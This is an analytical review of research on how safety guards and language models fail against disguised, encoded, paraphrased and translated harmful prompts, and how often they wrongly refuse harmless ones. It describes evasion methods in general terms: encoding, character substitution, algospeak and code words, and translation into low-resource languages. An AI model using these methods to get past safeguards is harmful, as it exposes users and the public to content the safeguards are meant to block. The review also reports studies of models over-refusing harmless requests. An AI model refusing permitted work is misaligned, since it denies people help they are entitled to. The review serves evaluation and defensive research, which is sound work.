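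An earlier version of the guard missed 67.5% of harmful prompts written in one kind of disguise. The disguise used in testing differed from the one used in training by only a few letters. After the developers made the two match and rebalanced the training data, the guard missed 12.5%. It had apparently learned to read one particular disguise rather than disguised text in general, so it could again miss many prompts written in a variant it wasn't trained on.

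The developers wrote this test set and used it while building their guard, which gives that guard an advantage. The other guards' results may not carry over to new attacks either. In Young (2025), *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public benchmark prompts to 33.8% on newly written ones, though the new prompts tested deceptive framing, not altered spelling.

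### When the main model can't read the message either

Bassani and Sanchez say that most language models can understand prompts altered in these ways, citing work from 2024 in which models understood encrypted messages. This is probably true of large models, especially since models have become much more capable since then. But Maddula (2026) found in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* that small models often don't understand such prompts.

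Maddula sent 300 harmful requests to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, in plain text and in six altered forms. Another model sorted the 10,500 replies into harmful answers, safe responses, failures to understand and unclear cases. Plain requests drew harmful answers 22.9% of the time, mostly from Mistral 7B. Requests altered with emoji or invisible characters remained readable and drew harmful answers 17% to 20% of the time. With encoded text or heavy character substitutions, the rate fell below 3%.

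The models failed to understand between 34% and 66% of these heavily altered requests, so a test that counted only harmful answers would make them appear to have become safer. Of the 343 plain requests that had drawn harmful answers, 299 led to misunderstandings when encoded and only 34 to safe responses. The models often claimed to have decoded the message and then answered something unrelated. One gave a recipe for tomato sauce, and another planned a pineapple-themed birthday party. The share of misunderstandings may be too high, because the judging model labeled responses this way more often than a human checker did.

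Encoded text is therefore most dangerous when a large model can read it but the guard protecting that model can't. If the company replaces the main model with a more capable one and keeps the old guard, the gap between what the two can read widens.

A model's refusals can also be misleading. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent four open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. When the researchers wrote both sets in lookalike letters and told the model that the text was encoded, it refused 99% of each. The other three models refused 91% to 93% of the harmful requests and 30% to 63% of the harmless ones. The four models differ greatly in how well they separate the two kinds of request, but they look almost equally safe if one counts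 only the harmful ones.

Much of Llama's reaction was to the instructions rather than the altered letters. When Zhang and colleagues kept the instructions but left the requests in plain text, Llama still refused 83% of the harmless ones. Another model, Qwen2.5 7B, hardly reacted to the instructions alone. To understand why a model refuses disguised text, researchers therefore need to test harmless requests both in the same disguise and in plain text with the same instructions. Maddula did not test harmless requests, so some of the safe responses in that study may also have been reactions to the format.

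### When to block unreadable text

A guard could block a message simply because it can't decode it. Detecting encoded text takes little computation, because encoded words break into many short tokens. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) divides the number of characters in a message by the number of tokens and flags the message if the result is below about 2.8. In the paper's example, a passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens in plain English and 294 when encoded, or 4.8 and 2.1 characters per token. On about 120,000 plain and encoded English prompts, the method was more than 99% accurate with four tokenizers.

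A detector that measures only whether text looks like ordinary language does not judge whether the text is harmful, so blocking everything it flags also blocks nearly all harmless encoded messages. Whether that is acceptable depends mainly on how many of those messages a product receives. Suppose a recipe assistant and a programming assistant each get 10 encoded attacks a day. The recipe assistant might also get two harmless encoded messages, and blocking all twelve would be reasonable. The programming assistant might get 300 harmless ones, because programmers routinely paste encoded data and error logs into a chat, and the same policy would block about 30 harmless messages for every attack it stops.

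Blocking encoded text is most justified when the main model can decode it and the guard can't. If neither can, the attack is likely to fail anyway, and blocking mostly saves the user from a nonsensical reply. There is less need to block if the guard can decode the text and classify its content. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a small guard that decodes one common code before classifying the text, caught all 100 harmful prompts written in that code. Decoding works only for codes the guard's developers anticipated, so a product might decode what it can and block the rest.

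Misspellings are a poor target for such a policy because honest people make them all the time and the main model can usually read them. A threshold low enough to allow ordinary typos will also allow lightly disguised words, which the guard has to judge by their meaning.

Ordinary Chinese and Arabic text also has few characters per token, so the filter mistakes it for encoded text. Zychlinski and Kainan solve this with a second tokenizer, trained mainly on English, which identifies text in other scripts so that the filter can exempt it. The filter therefore doesn't check for encoded Chinese or Arabic, which they left out because they found no solid evidence that such attacks succeed.

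When a guard blocks a message it can't read, the reply "I couldn't read this, please write it in plain text" delays an honest user by a few seconds, whereas a warning about harmful content would wrongly accuse them. If the guard records "unreadable" separately from "unsafe", its owner can also count how many of the blocked messages were harmless and stop blocking unreadable messages if there are too many.

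## Paraphrase, euphemism and false alarms

A program can undo a misspelling by recovering the original word. A paraphrase uses different, correctly spelled words, so there is nothing to restore, and a guard can catch it only by its meaning. Guards that rely on words pass harmful requests phrased in neutral terms and block harmless ones that contain alarming words.

### Why no table can undo a paraphrase

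A normalization is a function N that gives two texts the same output, N(x) = N(y), exactly when they are equivalent. This works for most spelling variants, such as a full-width c, because they stand for the same letters in any sentence. But the meaning of a phrase depends on context. In a café, "the usual" may mean cocoa for one customer and tea for the next.

Sameness of meaning is also a matter of degree. Most people would accept each neighboring pair in this series as close enough: cocoa, hot chocolate, a hot sweet drink, a hot drink. But a function that gives each neighboring pair the same output must give all four the same output, and because tea is also a hot drink, cocoa and tea would match too. Skeletons already have this problem with the Turkish ı and i, but with paraphrases it would give most of the language the same output.

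A language model could rewrite each message in blunt terms before the guard checks it. But this requires interpreting what the message means, and the result can be wrong or vary between runs.

### Four kinds of paraphrase

A synonym is another ordinary name for the same thing, such as "hot chocolate" for "cocoa". Most things have only a few, so a list can include them.

A euphemism is a conventional mild expression, such as "let go" for "fired". Dictionaries record euphemisms too, but these expressions usually have innocent meanings as well, so a list that contains "let go" will also flag advice on climbing ropes.

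An indirect description identifies something without naming it, as in "the drink people make by stirring the ground seeds of a tropical tree into hot milk". People can write an unlimited number of such descriptions using only common words. To identify what is being described, the guard has to combine facts about the world.

A code word means something only because a group has agreed on it. If some friends call cocoa "umbrella", no dictionary connects the two. Even a very capable guard may miss the code word because it lacks information about the group.

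The main model can usually interpret the first three kinds, so they are a serious problem for a lexical guard. The guards that Bassani and Sanchez tested missed between 3% and 51% of veiled prompts. A private code word is less useful against a chatbot, because the model can't interpret it either. The user can explain it, but a guard that processes the whole conversation then receives the explanation too.

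### Algospeak

For years, social media users have avoided automatic moderation with language they call "algospeak". *Stronger Together* (2025) gives examples such as "unalive" for kill or die, "seggs" for sex and "Opposite of Love" for hate. Algospeak includes phonetic misspellings such as "seggs" as well as paraphrases.

Many people who use algospeak mean no harm. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes creators who use algospeak to get around moderation they consider excessive, and who can lose income when the platform suppresses their videos. A guard that treats "unalive" as proof of harm would also block people talking about a death in the family.

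Adding new words to a list helps only for a while. According to *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026), platforms ban terms, users coin replacements, and once innocuous references take on a meaning for insiders. The list must then either omit an ordinary word or flag everyone who uses it.

Disguise also has a cost for the writer, because it loses readers. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, express the trade-off as a product. If U(d) is the share of readers who understand a message at disguise level d, and D(d) is the probability that a detector flags it, the writer does best at the level that maximizes

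U(d) × [1 − D(d)]

This resembles the formula for a guarded chatbot, with human readers in place of the main model and no refusal.

Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and altered each in seven ways at five strengths, changing up to about half the words and producing 700 items. They asked seven language models to judge whether each item was misinformation and, in a separate test, to restore the altered words.

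Respelling words by familiar rules, such as writing 3 for e, made little difference. GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of the respelled statements at the highest strength. Code words worked much better, with 80% of statements passing at the second-highest strength, and paraphrase fell between the two.

However, the models lost the meaning of code words before they stopped flagging the statements. With a single code word, GPT-4o-mini restored the original word only 40% of the time. The other models also failed to restore it in most statements with about one code word, but they missed most of the misinformation only when statements contained roughly two to four. In an attack on a chatbot, the main model would therefore often understand the code words no better than the guard.

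The experiment also makes detection look worse than it was. Once enough nouns in a false claim about masks have been replaced with unrelated words, the sentence is no longer about masks, and a detector that doesn't know the code is right not to classify it as misinformation. The restoration test required a 95% match with the original wording, so a model that answered "hot chocolate" instead of "cocoa" would fail despite having understood. Fillies and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, with no human readers and no algospeak from real communities.

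### Harmless text with alarming words

One standard example of the opposite error, a false alarm, is "kill a process". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the version "How to kill a python process", which contains the phrase "how to kill a python".

Röttger and colleagues released XSTest in 2023, with 250 safe prompts like this in ten categories. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, call it the first benchmark dedicated to exaggerated refusal, which means declining safe requests that look unsafe. Developers now run it on guards as well, and good guards have little room left to improve on it. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a guard that wrongly flags 4.80% of the safe prompts, or 12 of the 250. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents another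 guard's rate of 4.00%, or 10 prompts, as an improvement.

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, extended XSTest to 340 safe prompts in 12 types, including a question about how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights. They tested main models without separate guards, so the results are the models' own refusals. The rate of full or partial refusal was 3.9% for DeepSeek-R1, 5.4% for Llama 3.3, 21.1% for DeepSeek-Coder and 27.4% for Qwen2-VL. (The paper's text gives 57.2% for Qwen2-VL, but its results for the 12 types fit the lower figure.) Qwen2-VL refused 40% of the prompts about harmless targets like the Christmas lights, and DeepSeek-R1 refused none.

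Qwen2-VL also refused more of the unsafe prompts than DeepSeek-R1, about 91% against 81%, but its refusal rate on safe prompts was more than twenty percentage points higher. All four models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current products.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes these errors to harmless phrasing in the harmful requests used for safety training, which the model learns to associate with refusal along with the harmful content. If many of those requests began with "Give me step-by-step instructions for", the model would be slightly more likely to refuse a request for a cocoa recipe that began the same way. In the paper's measurements, the harmless requests that a model rejected were closer to this kind of phrasing, in the model's internal representation, than the ones it accepted.

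Moving a detector's threshold doesn't always fix false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) on harmless writing about security. The texts they wrongly blocked scored near the top of the scale, among the real attacks, so no threshold could separate the two. Adding more training examples of the same kind didn't help either.

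But a guard shouldn't learn to ignore alarming words, because sometimes a single word changes how risky a request is. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three biology prompts. Each set repeats the same protein-design task, once for an ordinary human protein, once for a protein from a dangerous microbe, and once for a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled microbe. Only the target and its description change the risk.

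They subtracted each model's refusal rate on the harmless prompts from its rate on the riskiest ones, the same calculation that revealed the Granite Guardian models' weakness on disguised spelling. Among 19 models tested in May 2026, Grok 4.20 best distinguished the riskiest prompts from the harmless ones, with a difference of 79 percentage points, but ranked only seventh by total refusals.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards conservatively and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic later introduced a stricter classifier, which flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut blocks on biology by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms.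 It is unclear how many of these false alarms came from individual words. They also disrupt users less than a flat block would, because Anthropic sends a flagged request to a less capable model, which can still answer it.

### Whom automated moderation protects and whom it silences

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) argues that missed harm and false alarms have a single cause. Moderation systems judge a message by how it looks instead of what it does. They therefore silence people whose ordinary speech resembles abuse, and they fail to protect people when abuse takes a form the system hasn't learned. The paper proposes defining harm by behavior, such as threatening someone, isolating them or demanding money. People do these things in every language, though with different words.

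The evidence on silencing is strongest for English. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Part of the bias came from the people who labeled the data, since they rated fewer tweets as offensive when they knew the likely dialect. In 2021, Dias Oliva and colleagues found that a widely used toxicity scorer rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, apparently because it scored friendly mock insults as real ones.

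Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in solidarity, show the mechanism more clearly. On HateCheck, a test suite from 2021, four systems correctly judged only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of these words but were almost perfect on harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but very little in-group speech. If so, the systems could learn that a rude word is sometimes harmless, but only from communities the data covered.

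Some harmful messages contain none of the words a lexical guard matches. A message asking a child to keep a secret from their mother is innocent from an older sibling planning a surprise present but alarming from an adult stranger. The wording can be identical, so distinguishing the two requires knowing the sender and the rest of the conversation.

Sabadin and colleagues tested the claim about existing systems on five open systems in eleven languages. Each system classified hateful statements without slurs or swearing, and harmless texts that look hateful, such as replies that quote an insult to object to it. The table shows results for three of the systems and three of the languages. PolyGuard is a guard model trained for 17 languages. Romanized Hindi is Hindi written in Latin letters.

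| | Keyword list | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless texts flagged** | | | |
| English | 52.7% | 26.2% | 60.7% |
| Arabic | 4.3% | 28.7% | 69.0% |
| Romanized Hindi | 0.0% | 19.9% | 56.7% |
| **Hateful texts missed** | | | |
| English | 60.7% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 100.0% | 63.4% | 15.9% |
| Romanized Hindi | 100.0% | 77.1% | 40.0% |

In English, the keyword list flagged 52.7% of the harmless texts but only 39.3% of the hateful ones, so it did worse than a coin toss.

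The case against the guard models is weaker. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often a system scored a random hateful text above a random harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. They compared this with the accuracy of individual native speakers, averaged over the two kinds of text. The systems scored reliably below the speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, and the researchers conclude that all five systems still judge texts largely by form. But the two larger guards reached 84% and 87% in English on texts deliberately made to resemble each other, which a system that looked mainly at form could hardly do. They fell short of the human figure of 99%, but the English test kept only cases on which most annotators had agreed, and the guards were built to judge chatbot requests rather than hate speech.

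A comparison of two sizes of Qwen3Guard supports the idea of a common cause. In English, the 8-billion-parameter version flagged fewer harmless texts than the 0.6-billion-parameter version (26.2% against 41.3%) and missed less hate (8.6% against 15.0%). Changing the threshold could not have lowered both error rates. In Arabic and romanized Hindi, however, the larger version was hardly better at telling hate from harmless text.

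It is less clear that both errors fall on the same people. As Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge, most evidence of silencing concerns English dialects, while most evidence of missing protection concerns languages with little training data. PolyGuard made both errors often in Arabic, where it flagged more harmless texts than in any other language and missed more hate than in any except romanized Hindi. The keyword list, by contrast, produced the most false alarms in the languages it covered best and the most misses where it covered little. It flagged nothing in romanized Hindi because its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script, so a comparison of false alarms alone would suggest that it treated those speakers best.

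The claim that a system built around behavior would do better and treat languages more equally remains untested, and the test sets needed to check it don't exist for fraud, coercion or grooming. Such a system would still have to understand each language well enough to recognize a threat in it. All three authors run or advise a company that builds such systems, which is a reason for some caution about the proposed remedy. Their ties to the company matter less for the experiment, which used public data and open models that anyone can check.

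### Old prompts and new ones

If guards learn what harmful prompts usually look like, they should do worse on harmful prompts that look unfamiliar. Young tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Qwen3Guard-8B did best, classifying 85.3% correctly, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the 1,300 public prompts to 33.8% on the 145 new ones. Young suggests that the guard had overfitted to public benchmarks or had seen them in training.

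Accuracy fell partly because the mix of prompts changed. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were safe, but only 10 of the new ones were. A guard that passes nearly everything gets the safe prompts right, so its accuracy drops when there are fewer of them, even if it catches the same share of unsafe prompts. Young's totals are enough to calculate that share. The ranges below cover every possible result on the ten new safe prompts.

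| Guard | Fall in accuracy (points) | Unsafe public prompts caught | Unsafe new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B fell 26 points because the two sets had different mixes of safe and unsafe prompts. It caught about a fifth of the unsafe prompts in both. Qwen3Guard-8B and WildGuard-7B actually performed much worse.

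That could mean that the guards had memorized familiar wording, or that the new prompts were harder. Many public prompts ask bluntly for something harmful or use well-known jailbreak scripts, while most of the new ones present the request as research or company business. A guard can miss such indirect descriptions without having memorized anything.

Some of the new prompts may not be harmful. One asks for a late refund because the customer's grandmother has died. Another, which Young lists as a boundary case, asks which household chemicals people should never mix. The guards allowed nearly 88% of the boundary cases that Young expected them to block or that counted as missed harm, but they were arguably right to allow questions like the one about chemicals.

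Young also wrapped the prompts in seven different instruction templates, and Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only one point. Young takes this as a sign that the guard understands harm, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it overfitted. The result supports neither claim, because the prompts themselves stayed the same.

The most likely explanation is that the new prompts were harder and some of the labels were doubtful, though memorization may also have contributed. Young accepts that the data can't prove contamination. Testing the guards on equally blunt rewordings of the public prompts, and on new blunt requests about other subjects, could settle the question. A guard that had memorized wording would do worse on both sets than on the originals, while one that only has trouble with indirect requests would do about as well.

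## Translation and whether refusals carry across languages

Translation changes the words of a message but keeps its meaning, so a guard that matches English words won't detect it. Free tools do this in seconds, with no skill required. Unless a product has guards that work in the other language, it relies mainly on the main model to refuse. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, reports that developers designed most safety training for English, so a model that refuses a request in English may not refuse it in Javanese.

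In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4's refusals often did not carry across languages. Results from 2026 are mixed. Some studies found almost no difference in safety between languages, and one found models that were least safe in English. Another reports that translation turned between a fifth and nearly half of a model's safe answers into unsafe ones.

### What the first studies found

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate harmful English prompts into 12 languages and sent them to GPT-4. Fewer than 1% of the prompts got past the model's safeguards in English, compared with below 15% in high-resource languages and 79% in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models.

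The 79% is a worst case because it counts a prompt as successful if at least one of the low-resource languages got it through. The most effective single language worked for about half of the prompts, still a large increase from under 1%. Yong and colleagues point out that about 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages, and that translation tools make the attack available to people who speak none of them.

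In the same year, Deng and colleagues released MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages. They found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as prompts in high-resource ones. As Sabadin and colleagues note, this can happen even when nobody intends an attack. People who simply write in their own language can get less protection than English speakers.

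### MultiJail on newer models

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated MultiJail on 13 newer models and collected 81,900 responses, two for every combination of prompt, language and model. On average, 22.2% of responses were unsafe in the high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese) and 24.5% in the low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). The difference, previously threefold, was now 2.3 percentage points.

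Most of the remaining gap came from a few models. Nine of the 13 had gaps of at most 1.5 points in either direction, and the four models from OpenAI and Anthropic were all within half a point. Lee and colleagues write that Google's models were also within one point, but their list gives 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro. Three open models, two of them small models from 2024, had much larger gaps of 8.8, 9.4 and 17.4 points.

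The paper's significance tests deserve little weight, and the sizes of the gaps are more informative. The paper reports that the overall 2.3-point difference is not statistically significant, although a standard test on so many responses would normally find it highly significant. It also marks one model's 1.5-point gap as significant but not another's 17.4-point gap.

A small gap between languages also doesn't mean that a model is safe, since a model that answers a quarter of harmful prompts in every language has no gap.

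### Why a model fails in one language and not another

A failure rate can reflect several causes. The model may be bad at refusing in any language, the prompt may be hard to recognize as harmful, or the language may be difficult for every model. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes with item response theory, which educational testers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions.

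They gave the MultiJail prompts to 16 models, most of them at four settings of randomness, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, for a total of 1.9 million responses, and GPT-5.2 graded them. The formula gives the probability that configuration *j* answers prompt *i* safely in language *L*:

P(safe) = σ(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

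The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The other terms are:

- θ_j, the configuration's general tendency to answer safely
- δ_jL, how much safer (if positive) or less safe (if negative) this configuration is in language L than its general tendency suggests
- β_i, how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English
- γ_L, how much harder language L makes prompts in general, for all configurations
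- τ_iL, the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language, once the formula has accounted for everything else
- α_i, how sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there.

Suppose a model has θ = 2 and a prompt has α = 1 and β = 0. In English, the model answers safely with probability σ(2), or 88%. In another language, suppose γ and τ are both 0.5 and the model's δ is −0.3. The number in brackets falls to 1.7 − 1.0 = 0.7, and the probability of a safe answer falls to 67%. For a different model with the same θ but a δ of +1.2, the number is 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2, and the probability is 90%. This model is slightly safer in the other language than in English, although the language makes the prompt harder for every model.

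The data alone are not enough to distinguish a language that is difficult overall from one in which many separate prompts happen to be difficult. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also pushed the other τ values towards zero unless the data clearly supported a larger one. The estimates depend on these choices, though the main results changed little when they used other languages as the reference.

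### Models that are least safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 were less safe in English than in any of the other nine languages. If all ten languages were equally safe, English would come last in about six by chance. But configurations of the same model behave alike, so counting models is fairer. English came last for 6 of the 16 models, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

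Sixteen of the 22 belong to xAI's Grok family, whose configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Four more are versions of a single DeepSeek model that failed about 3% of the time overall, so its differences between languages are probably small.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on XSafety, another multilingual set, with 53 configurations. English again ranked last for safety in 22 of them, but half of the Grok configurations had dropped out of this group and eight GPT configurations had joined it. The evidence that English is not always the safest language is therefore fairly good, but which models show the reversal seems to depend on the prompts.

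The low-resource languages did cause more trouble with particular prompts. After allowing for the general effect of the language, 44% of the prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Requests about physical things, such as theft and weapons, had larger gaps than requests about abstract subjects, such as discrimination.

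θ and δ are flawed measures of good judgment because the test scores any refusal as safe, even when the prompt is harmless. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts benign or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. A model that seems safer outside English may therefore just refuse more prompts of every kind there. Lee and colleagues found that some models refused up to about twice as many harmless prompts in Korean as in English.

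### Studies that still find a gap

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages, far more languages than MultiJail covers. The bypass rate is the share of prompts a model answered safely in English that it then answered unsafely after translation. It averaged between 21.9% and 44.4%, depending on the model. The risk was concentrated in some language families, which were broadly the same across models.

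*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that translated prompts succeeded 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals against four open models. These ratios don't show how often the English prompts succeeded.

A joint evaluation by government institutes from several countries found a smaller difference. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages including Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. The institutes newly translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override the model's instructions. Answers had to be both safe and relevant to count as acceptable. For both models, the other languages generally lagged slightly behind English but stayed within about 10% to 15% of it. Mandarin Chinese and Japanese also lagged,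 even though they have plenty of training data.

The study's main strength is that people checked the answers in every language, and their verdict overrode the automated judge's. But the results come from a single run, most languages had few annotators, and annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes a much smaller test that anyone can repeat on a laptop in about two hours. Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English, but gave unsafe answers to 35 of 375 prompts (9.3%) in five other languages. Of the 125 non-English prompts with accompanying background text, 24 got unsafe answers, compared with 11 of the other 250. Gaikwad also tried 25 prompts about copyright but left them out because they measured ability instead of safety. The model would reproduce English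 song lyrics on request but couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics.

This result agrees with Lee and colleagues, who found their largest gap, 17.4 points, in the same model. Gaikwad suggests that the drop from 79% in 2023 to 9.3% is consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the 79% comes from a different model and uses the most successful of several languages for each prompt, while the 9.3% is an average over languages.

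### How chance creates a bypass rate

Migone counts only prompts that the model answered safely in English, because translation bypasses nothing if the model already answers unsafely in English. But language models don't always give the same answer twice. Larsen, whom Zhang and colleagues cite, found in 2025 that between 18% and 28% of prompts drew both refusals and compliance as the random seed and temperature changed. This variation would put the bypass rate above zero even if translation made no difference.

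Suppose a model is equally safe in English and in another language, L. It answers 700 of 1,000 harmful prompts safely every time. On the other 300, it gives an unsafe answer half the time in either language, as if it flipped a coin. One run in each language would on average give these results:

| | Unsafe in L | Safe in L | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in English | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Safe in English | 75 | 775 | 850 |
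| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The unsafe rate is 15% in both English and L, but 75 of the 850 prompts that got a safe answer in English got an unsafe one in L, a bypass rate of 8.8%. Repeating the same prompts in English would also give a rate of 8.8%.

More generally, let p_i be the probability of an unsafe answer to prompt *i*, the same in both languages. The expected bypass rate is then approximately

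Σ p_i(1 − p_i) ÷ Σ (1 − p_i)

This rate is zero only if the model's answer to every prompt is certain. It can't exceed the model's overall unsafe rate, because selecting prompts that were safe in English tends to remove those most likely to get unsafe answers. In the example, it is 8.8%, compared with an overall unsafe rate of 15%.

Under that limit, chance alone could produce the 21.9% bypass rate Migone reports only if the model gave unsafe answers to at least 21.9% of the English prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, every configuration outside the Grok family had an unsafe rate below 12% across all languages. Migone used different prompts and models, so the limit may have been higher in that study, but chance probably explains only part of rates as high as 44.4%.

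The bypass rate also leaves out the 75 prompts that were answered unsafely in English but safely in L. A model can therefore be safer in L than in English and still have a positive bypass rate. This would be true of the Grok models, which were safer in Bengali, if they answered even a few prompts safely in English but unsafely in Bengali.

A researcher could correct for chance by running the English prompts twice and subtracting the share of safe answers that turn unsafe on the second run. Without this baseline, it is easy to overstate the effect of translation. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), which covers 210,000 model-prompt pairs, describes translation as a "one-step, off-the-shelf jailbreak vector". Supporting that description would require knowing how many of the refused prompts would have succeeded on a second attempt in English.

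Migone also warns against ranking models by bypass rate. Nine of the ten models changed rank across three ways of selecting the prompts, although all three estimate the same quantity from the same underlying responses.

### Different languages, models and prompts

The studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest, because they tested different things. Lee et al. and Zhang et al. both used MultiJail, whose three low-resource languages each have tens of millions of speakers or more, so their results provide little evidence about languages with far less text online. MultiJail has also been public since 2023, so developers could have trained or tested their models on it, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

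The term "low-resource" is used loosely. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) discusses an earlier 14-language study of refusal that described Polish, Thai and Yoruba as mid- or low-resource. Polish and Thai have far more language technology than Yoruba, which was the only clearly low-resource language of the 14. An average over such a group can hide a serious failure in one language.

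The choice of model matters at least as much. The largest gaps in Lee and colleagues' list are for open models, and both the joint evaluation and Gaikwad tested only open models. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found that single translated prompts in four African languages were ineffective against commercial chatbots, though multi-turn conversations worked better.

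The form of the prompt can reverse the result even when the language and models stay the same. In the main experiment of *ROK-FORTRESS*, experts translated 1,235 harmful requests between English and Korean. Most of the requests used a story, a role or some other device meant to get past refusals. On a harm scale from 0 to 100, the 14 models scored about 10 points lower on average in Korean, so Korean looked safer.

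Lee and colleagues then removed the wrapping and left short, direct requests. The average difference between the languages almost disappeared, but only because opposite results cancelled out. Five closed models complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English, while five open models complied 6 points more often. The likely reason is that the authors had refined the wrapped prompts against American models. Those prompts depended on wording and cultural details that translation can spoil, so the open models looked safer in Korean than they were.

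Adapting prompts to a culture doesn't consistently make them more effective. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, prompts adapted to local cultures succeeded less often than plain translations against most of the leading models, but more often against two others.

The evidence suggests that plain translation into a widely spoken language now makes little difference to most leading commercial models. It still weakens the refusals of many open models, especially small ones. Migone provides the main evidence on leading models in less common languages. That evidence points to a real weakness, but chance and the quality of the translations make the size of that weakness uncertain.

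### Bad translations and unreliable judges

A harmful request can become harmless in translation. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 of MultiJail's translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The raters found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with notable problems, although the dataset's creators had used native translators. One prompt about starting a car without its key had become a question about warming a car. Answering the translated question is harmless, but a judge who compares the answer with the English original may still mark it as unsafe.

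Translation mistakes explain some extreme cases but not the general pattern. Among the 50 most extreme gaps between a prompt's difficulty in English and in another language, six involved severe mistranslations, compared with two expected by chance. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Cultural differences may explain some of the rest. Native speakers reviewed 30 accurate translations with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution or a phrase that sounds less threatening in the other language.

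Poor translation is a more serious problem for Migone, because translation tools are much less reliable in rare languages. The risk ranking of languages that the models had in common can't be separated from how often the translations failed. But the ranking also varied between models, and this variation remained after every control. If all ten models received the same translations, bad translation alone can't explain why they responded differently.

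Automated judges are another source of error. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with other models as the judge, the measured unsafe rates of three configurations changed by −1.1 to +3.8 points. Many of the gaps between languages are smaller than that.

A judge that is equally strict in every language would still measure the gap correctly, but judges may not be equally strict. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between GPT-5.2 and two human evaluators using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.96 for English but 0.73 to 0.74 for Bengali, Chinese and Javanese. These figures are rough because they are based on 30 responses per language, and for most languages the evaluators had to rely on Google Translate.

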